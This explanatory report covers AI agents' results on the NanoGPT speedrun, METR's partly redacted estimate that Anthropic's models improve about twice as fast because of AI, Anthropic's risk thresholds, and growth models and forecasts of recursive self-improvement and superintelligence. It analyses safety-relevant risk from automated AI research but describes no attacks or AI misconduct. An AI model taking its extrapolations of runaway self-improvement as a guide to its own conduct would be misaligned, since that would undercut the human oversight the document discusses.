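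Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents beat the human record on this version in May 2026. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 steps of the best human entry. The experiments used about 14,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $42,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

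In August, the company repeated the experiment without internet access, so that agents couldn't look up other entries. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry at the time, which the contest hadn't yet accepted, needed 2,600.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human entry closed |
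|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 reached that point in less than nine days. GPT-5.5 had beaten the human record in May but closed only 8% of the gap in August. Its August run lasted about a day and used far less compute, so the results don't show how much of its earlier success depended on seeing other people's work.

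The ranking is approximate. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, which is more than the gap between some adjacent models in the table. Fable 5's large lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Most models had similar ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully. They repeated tests with borderline results, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one bad result. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful change because of bugs in its own code. Human pretraining teams need the same experimental skills when they compare small models.

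None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published ones, which could have been in the models' training data. Prime Intellect doesn't know whether this reflects a limit on the models' abilities or the narrowness of the contest. Human entrants mostly reused existing ideas too, so an agent that only recombines known methods can still make training cheaper, but it won't invent a new method comparable to Muon.

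### What the agents' work costs

In a July study of the original, timed contest, METR (2026) proposed comparing agents with people by giving both the same budget, including the cost of experiments. METR calls the budget above which people achieve more than the agent the agent's "expenditure horizon". Agents tend to do better with small budgets because they find the easy improvements quickly and then run out of ideas.

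Two frequent contributors told METR that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then had six agents try to improve on a speedrun record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,000.

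At METR's rate, $3,000 of human work buys an improvement of about 1.2%. Between February 2025 and March 2026, entrants cut the time from 3.0 minutes to 1.43, equivalent to about 74 successive improvements of 1%, or roughly $185,000 of labour. METR concludes that agents working alone haven't dramatically changed progress in this contest. The comparison is uncertain because the human cost comes mainly from two interviews and METR thinks its agents wasted money on experiments. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR also didn't test people working together with agents, which is how laboratories mostly use them.

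A month earlier, Recursive's system had achieved a somewhat better result, cutting the record by 2.8%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. The company's announcement does not include a cost to compare with that of METR's agents.

### Research with a less definite goal

These contests all have a fixed target and a quick, reliable score. Anthropic has tested Claude on a more open-ended problem from AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The scale ran from 0%, the performance of the weak supervisor alone, to 100%, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

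The agents designed all the experiments themselves, so this is better evidence of research ability than the test of speeding up code. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Pretraining teams also run into methods that work only in small models, and an agent can't solve that problem just by running more small experiments.

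In September 2026, OpenAI made the broader claim that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks while people decide what to work on. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements and doesn't include an estimate of how much cheaper such a system has made pretraining.

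## METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models improve

METR has tried to measure how much faster a company's models improve when its researchers use AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI. METR saw detailed figures on pretraining, but Anthropic didn't let it publish most of the evidence it had found most useful.

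### What METR saw and what Anthropic withheld

METR's staff did the work between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and received a wide range of internal data, which thezvi lists:

- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models
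- past gains in algorithmic efficiency and model strength, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL)
- improvements in data efficiency and in how fully the chips were used
- training compute
- staff numbers, and which people were responsible for which advances
- the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys.

In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

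The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that this information could help other developers make faster progress. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would have let other researchers try to work out which was right, though they might not have succeeded.

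METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

### How the AECI combines benchmarks

METR's main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In a common form of the method, a model of ability A is expected to solve this share of a benchmark of difficulty D:

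share solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

The constant k sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. With k = 0.1 and two invented benchmarks, the formula gives:

| Model's ability | Score on easier benchmark (D = 150) | Score on harder benchmark (D = 170) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 12% |
| 160 | 73% | 27% |
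| 170 | 88% | 50% |
| 180 | 95% | 73% |
| 190 | 98% | 88% |

A model that scored 73% on the easier benchmark and one that scored 27% on the harder one would both get an ability score of 160, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect Anthropic's tests to Epoch AI's public ones, so a score on one index can't be compared directly with a score on the other.

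The index becomes less precise as models approach the maximum scores on its benchmarks. As ability rises from 180 to 190, the score on the easier benchmark increases by only three points, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated.

### Estimating the change in pace

Anthropic detects acceleration by plotting its models' scores against time and fitting two straight lines that meet at a break. The acceleration is the ratio of the second line's slope to the first's. METR put the break in October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

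LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and put the recent trend at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. This agrees with METR's statement, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

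The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption matters because ability has no natural unit. In the formula above, ten more points always multiply the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks by 2.7. If a benchmark has more extremely hard tasks than the formula assumes, gaining the last few per cent takes more ability than the formula implies, and the newest models, which score near the top, have improved by more than the index shows. If it has fewer, they have improved by less.

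Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's estimate was also higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. The system card for Opus 5.5, in September, had put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

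Two straight lines may also be the wrong shape for the trend. Epoch AI compares several curves when it tests capability trends for acceleration, including a single line, a line with one break, and curves that bend gradually. If Anthropic's pace has been rising gradually, its current pace is higher than the average since October 2025.

### A jump or a lasting change

Part of the rise may have been a single jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models. dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits METR's chart quite well. For example, if Anthropic's scores rose for half a year at the old rate of 15 points a year, jumped by 9 points, and then rose for another half year at 1.63 times the old rate, they would gain 7.5 + 9 + 12.2, or about 29 points, the same as under METR's trend. But if the new slope continued, they would gain about 24 points the next year,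 compared with 29 under METR's trend.

A one-time jump followed by improvement at the old rate is harder to defend. thezvi considers it a valid reading of the public models alone, but the unreleased models continued to improve faster than the old trend.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggesting that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale RL for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. The best score on the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Most of that speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast.

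This is a serious alternative because it explains the size of the change without help from AI researchers. METR partly accepts this explanation, since it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is over what has kept the pace high since then. METR saw Anthropic's data on RL progress, which could help decide between the two explanations, but the data isn't public.

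### Attributing the speedup to AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and some of the steps behind it are easier to check than others.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster. Compute could still have been important. If it grew fourfold every year, for example, it could contribute the same amount of progress each year, and something else would have to explain why progress sped up. Mythos could also have been much larger than earlier models while staying on the existing compute trend. Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute, so outsiders have to rely on METR on this point.

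METR had thought substantial acceleration unlikely. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so a faster pace without faster growth in compute would require a large increase in some other input.

One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. METR had data on staff numbers and on who had produced which advances. The public doesn't have this data and can test rival explanations only against the scores of released models, as nostalgebraist did.

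In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people voted with emoji and put little effort into their answers. A researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try many more ideas.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure and standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI writes longer or less useful code, the true gain in productivity is smaller. Some of Kwa's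 colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Even reliable productivity figures would overstate how much faster the models improve. If an experiment takes five days to program and five days to run, and AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the experiment takes 5.4 days instead of 10, only 1.8 times as fast. The extra experiments also compete for chips, and the best ideas may already have been tried.

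Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated this conversion in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Its best guess was that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast if all staff worked four times as fast. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.4, because 4^0.4 is about 1.74. Kwa's minimum of a twofold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and a true twelvefold gain 2.7 times as fast. Staff would have to work five to six times as fast to double the pace of progress. At the time, Redwood Research thought the real gain was only about 1.55 times, which implies progress 1.2 times as fast.

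Public evidence therefore supports some acceleration from AI, but not a share as specific as 80%. METR presumably narrowed the range using evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

The 80% also applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 15 to 29 points a year, AI would account for about 11 of the extra 14 points, or roughly 40% of current progress. The other 18 points would come from compute, people and other factors. At METR's lowest and highest estimates of the acceleration, 1.3 and 3 times, AI would add about a quarter of the old pace and 1.6 times the old pace, respectively.

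METR found that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. On its own, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". This fits METR's speedrun tests, in which agents working alone achieved much less than Claude's results on Anthropic's training-code task might suggest.

### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

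uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's own list of weaknesses in German. The AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. RL also works best on those tasks, so Anthropic's models may have improved less at open-ended work, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

Another concern is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration is the recent rate divided by the earlier rate, so a low earlier rate raises it. If Anthropic's normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, a recent rate of 29 would be an acceleration of 1.6.

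METR also fitted the trend to models from all developers and got an acceleration of only 1.4. It offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is improving.

In the other direction, some growth rates seem to have increased again recently, and Anthropic may automate more research. METR also saw signs that the AECI has sometimes understated the growth of models' practical effects. It could not say which group of errors was larger. Most of the team, but not all, shared the judgement of about 2x.

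### METR's finding on bottlenecks

METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. It found no evidence of a limit that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in this finding.

Part of this finding is relevant to whether laboratories are running out of training text. METR had access to Anthropic's figures on data efficiency, while outsiders can only compare published dataset sizes with estimates of the total supply. But a shortage could raise costs or slow progress without stopping it, and Anthropic redacted the details. METR also sees a significant risk that further progress will bring still faster acceleration, partly because it found no sharply diminishing returns.

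### Anthropic's own measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

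The index shows that Claude's role changed quickly, but it doesn't measure the pace of progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also speeds up much of the other 74%, while the tasks it leads still take time and supervision. Business Today also notes the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI systems produced.

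Anthropic had described the pace more cautiously in its August risk report, which covers February to July. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

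Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in the rating than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the February risk report. Its May review said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

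Whether the pace has doubled matters because Anthropic's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automating the work must plausibly explain the increase. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

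Her reading is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right. However, METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. A roughly twofold acceleration by METR's measure could therefore be less than twofold by Anthropic's.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied on the day METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own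 analysis within weeks, including its position against the threshold.

### The pace across all laboratories

The public ECI doesn't show a similar acceleration across the industry. After the break in 2024, the best score rose at a roughly constant rate, which Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 at 14 points a year. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic could still have sped up, because it was catching up. The ECI also excludes unreleased models, so it would show a very recent acceleration late.

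METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in 50% of attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revised figures of January 2026, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post attributes the faster pace partly to growing spending on RL and predicts that growth will slow once RL takes up a sizeable fraction of compute.

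Time horizons can't confirm METR's finding about Anthropic, because the faster trend in them began well before October 2025 and covers several companies. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by May 2026.

Combining companies in a comparison can also create an apparent acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026, which did not require either company to grow faster.

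### What can be credited to pretraining

No published estimate shows how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from pretraining. METR's public report doesn't break down either the acceleration or AI's contribution by training stage, and Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress that might have made such a breakdown possible.

The AECI measures finished models, so it can't show how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from post-training. If each stage used to add 7.5 points a year and the total is now 29, pretraining could still be adding 7.5 and post-training 21.5, or the reverse. The two stages also strengthen each other, so even Anthropic may be unable to fully separate their contributions.

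Total training compute wasn't growing faster than before, so if pretraining contributed to the speedup, it was probably through better methods, better data or a different division of compute. AI could help with all of these, since much of a pretraining team's work is programming and running small experiments. But AI could help just as much with RL, where it can also write training tasks and grade attempts.

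METR's chart gives two unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, the same dates as public models. dprkay takes this to mean that each unreleased model came from the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If he is right, that difference came from training after pretraining, so it doesn't show how much each new pretrained model added.

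Anthropic could provide much better evidence by publishing the losses of its successive base models on a fixed text, along with their training compute. OpenAI's chart showed such losses but didn't explain how the company had lowered them. So far, the public has no outside estimate of OpenAI's pace comparable to the one for Anthropic.

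## Whether progress in pretraining will keep speeding up

If AI assistance is the main reason that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, better assistants could raise the pace again. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, made the general argument in the 1960s. A machine smarter than people could design better machines, he wrote, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For pretraining, the argument has three premises:

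1. Better models find better training methods.
2. Better training methods produce better models.
3. Each round is faster than the last.

Good evidence supports the first two premises. AI agents have already improved on records in the NanoGPT speedrun, and better methods lower the loss. The third premise doesn't follow from them, because improvements usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress could slow down even if models helped more every year.

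### When feedback leads to acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a growth model that shows what the third premise requires. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed for a given performance falls. With constant elasticities, the simplest version is:

dA/dt = k × A^φ

The constant k stands for everything held fixed, such as the number of researchers and chips. If A is 1% higher, researchers add to it about φ% faster. The percentage growth rate is k × A^(φ−1), so it rises over time if φ is above 1 and falls if φ is below 1.

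Two effects make up φ:

φ = a + b × c

Here *a* is the direct effect of past progress on further progress. It is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where each advance takes more effort than the last. The other term is the feedback through AI, in which a 1% gain in efficiency raises the models' capability by *b* percent, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by *c* percent.

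Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5. If *c* is 0.8, φ is 0.8 and progress fades, but if *c* is 1.6, φ is 1.2 and progress accelerates. AI speeds up research in both cases, so evidence of a speedup isn't enough to establish the third premise.

For a realistic starting pace, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. That is a doubling of efficiency about every nine months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before:

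| | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 15.7 months | 9 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 31.3 months | 9 months | 2.6 months |
| All ten (about 1,000-fold) | 15 years | 7.5 years | 4.3 years |

If φ stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite in just under six years. That is impossible, so φ would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues expect φ to change over time, so a real acceleration could still end early.

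The figures in the table are for a fixed number of researchers and chips. Labs keep adding both, so their progress can speed up for a while even if φ is below 1. The doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself.

### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its report, Cotra started from the doubled pace and estimated, in several steps, how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers.

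Progress comes from both training compute and methods, so doubling its pace without faster compute growth requires methods to improve at more than twice their old rate. Suppose compute and methods each used to multiply a model's "effective compute" by 4 every year, for a total of 16. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or a factor of 256. Compute would still contribute a factor of 4, so methods would have to contribute 64, which is three years' worth at their old rate. Cotra estimates the required rate at roughly 2.5 to 3 times the old one, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

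Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally in finding better methods, so that progress on methods is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute). If experimental compute is held fixed, labour has to be 4 to 9 times as productive for progress to be 2 to 3 times as fast. She raises this estimate to about 10 times because researchers who move faster also reach the harder problems sooner.

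Cotra considers this surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's staff poll, but the poll was too informal to add much support. Redwood Research's earlier conversion implies a fivefold to sixfold gain, which is within Cotra's range before the final adjustment.

Cotra writes that if better models keep making researchers more productive, and the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez illustrates such compounding in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Progress that used to take two years, and now takes one, would next take six months, then three months, then six weeks. Anthropic would thus make six years of progress, at the old pace, in ten and a half months.

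METR has measured only one change of pace, so the repeated halving is an assumption, and part of Cotra's own reasoning counts against it. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the present pace, and its help must grow considerably faster for the pace to double again. If part of the acceleration was a one-time jump from the larger Mythos models, there is also less of it to extend. Toby Ord estimates the remaining speedup at about 1.4 times.

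Several people who study AI risk changed their forecasts after METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years, and that Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

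These revisions all respond to the same heavily redacted report, so they aren't independent confirmation. Even some people who expect rapid progress think others overestimate it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

### Could pretraining have a surge like the one in mathematics?

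In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests that, after the sudden run of mathematical results, a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027. He thinks a large change could come before the whole research process is automated, from AI contributing to the search for better pretraining algorithms. He also thinks most discussion of self-improving AI concentrates too much on when full automation will arrive.

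His main reason, besides the example of mathematics, is that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He also says that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models, but doesn't describe those contributions.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, also expects AI to automate AI research as it has automated mathematics. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) predicts much faster gains within a year or two.

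Pretraining, like mathematics, has a clearer score than much other research, because a method either lowers the loss or doesn't. But a computer can check a formal proof with fairly little compute, whereas testing a new training method requires a training run. The largest of the data experiments for Olmo 3 used a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At the speed of Meta's chips, that takes about 420 GPU-hours, or $830 at $2 an hour. A trial with a thousandth of the compute of a 10^27-operation frontier run takes about 690,000 GPU-hours, or $1.4 million.

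If one idea in a hundred works, finding it would cost about $83,000 with the small trials and $140 million with the larger ones. A laboratory would test most ideas only at the smaller size, but some that succeed there will fail later, as happened with several optimisers and with Meta's practice problems. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

The correction of Kaplan's scaling laws supports both sides. An AI system might have noticed some of the mistakes, such as the overlong warm-up, by reading the code. But establishing the better balance between model size and the amount of training text took hundreds of training runs.

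So far, AI agents have mostly recombined known methods, as they did in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests. That could change suddenly, as it did in mathematics. But any resulting surge in progress would probably appear first in small models, and full-size models would improve only as fast as laboratories could test the gains at that scale.

### Whether research effort can replace experiments

Cotra's square-root rule assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experimental compute, although with diminishing returns. With a hundred times as much labour and the same chips, researchers would find better methods ten times as fast, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from each one.

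There may be a limit to this. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, by Whitfill and Wu and by Ho and Whitfill, on the possibility that capable models and experimental compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. A standard formula covers the range of possibilities:

speed = (½ L^r + ½ E^r)^(1/r)

L is research labour and E is experimental compute, both measured relative to today. With E fixed at 1, the assumed value of r determines how much extra labour helps:

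| Research labour | Easy to substitute (r = 0.5) | Cotra's rule (r close to 0) | Hard to substitute (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times as fast | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 2 times |

In the last column, even unlimited labour can at most double the pace of progress on methods. In that case, AI labour alone couldn't produce the 2.5- to 3-fold increase that Cotra thinks is needed to double the overall pace. METR's finding is therefore some evidence that the limit is higher than twofold, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments. The public version of METR's report leaves that possibility open, because it rules out faster growth only in training compute.

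Even if the limit isn't slowing progress today, it could after a few more rounds of improvement. AI lowers the cost of labour first, so experiments become a larger share of the total cost. They already made up 70% to 90% of it in most of METR's speedrun tests. Human scientific judgement could also become scarce if agents can do most parts of a project but can't tell which projects are worth doing.

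### Two estimates from before METR's report

In work published in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They estimated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), their measure of capability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to be self-sustaining. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point had added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

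Compounding widens the gap between a 9% and a 15% gain per ECI point. The best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, so research productivity would grow 3.3-fold in a year at 9% and 7.1-fold at 15%.

Cunningham and Whitfill, both of METR, call the calibration in their METR note (2026) "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also cite evidence that the effect of each point has been growing. Anthropic's staff polls are consistent with that. According to The Indian Express, the twelvefold gain was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% a point, productivity doubles in about five points. If the internal model was less than five points better than Mythos 5 on the ECI, these self-reports would put the feedback above the threshold. The size of that difference isn't public.

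The paper also distinguishes "narrow" skills, such as raising a benchmark score or making a training program more efficient, from broader work. AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills without improving as much at the broader work. METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks, and a lack of broader skills could eventually slow pretraining research.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, also from September 2026, he says he thinks the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that each point's effect on research would have to be only about 1.7 times as large. The two calculations aren't the same, but such different answers show how much depends on the assumptions.

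Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research. Without human help, models completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time at a task length of about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's coding tasks, METR had estimated the 80% task length for Claude Mythos Preview at three hours, 12 times as long. The tasks and companies differ, so the ratio isn't precise, but it is a good reason not to infer research ability from benchmarks.

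This evidence counts more against full automation than against acceleration. At Anthropic, the speedup came mostly from AI assisting people, and a model that needs a researcher's help every 15 minutes can still save that researcher days of programming. The flat trend is also hard to interpret, because researchers may give better models harder tasks. OpenAI's figures end in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

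Both estimates predate METR's report and apparently haven't been revised since. Accepting METR's central finding would probably raise the 9% figure, but not necessarily past 15%, because other inputs may have contributed to the faster pace. Anthropic has since made a stronger claim than METR. Rodriguez reports that in its latest IPO filing, the company says it has crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

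### How long training compute can keep growing

Compute for pretraining has recently grown about fourfold a year, and this growth has also supported the search for better methods. Bigger clusters let researchers run more trials, and some of the most valuable methods help more at larger scales. In the example where methods and compute each contribute a factor of 4 a year, if compute's contribution fell to a factor of 2, methods would have to contribute a factor of 8 to keep the overall pace the same. They would need to make as much progress each year as they previously made in a year and a half.

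Growth in AI computing has so far come partly from using up factory capacity that already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. Chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could switch factories to AI chips. They can't repeat that switch once most of the suitable factory capacity has moved.

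OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The later H100 performs about three times as well, so a run with a hundred times the compute would need roughly 800,000 H100s for the same length of time, according to Transformer. To increase training compute a hundredfold every two years, a lab's computing capacity would have to grow tenfold a year, which Josh You of Epoch AI considers unrealistic. He thinks a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, though that still means growing almost fivefold a year.

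Newer chips are more powerful, but installing them takes time. Nesov, who analyses AI hardware in forum posts, expects a large Nvidia system announced for 2027 to be only partly built out in 2028 and mostly built out in 2029. If AI designed a much better training method next year, labs would have to use it mainly on hardware they had already ordered.

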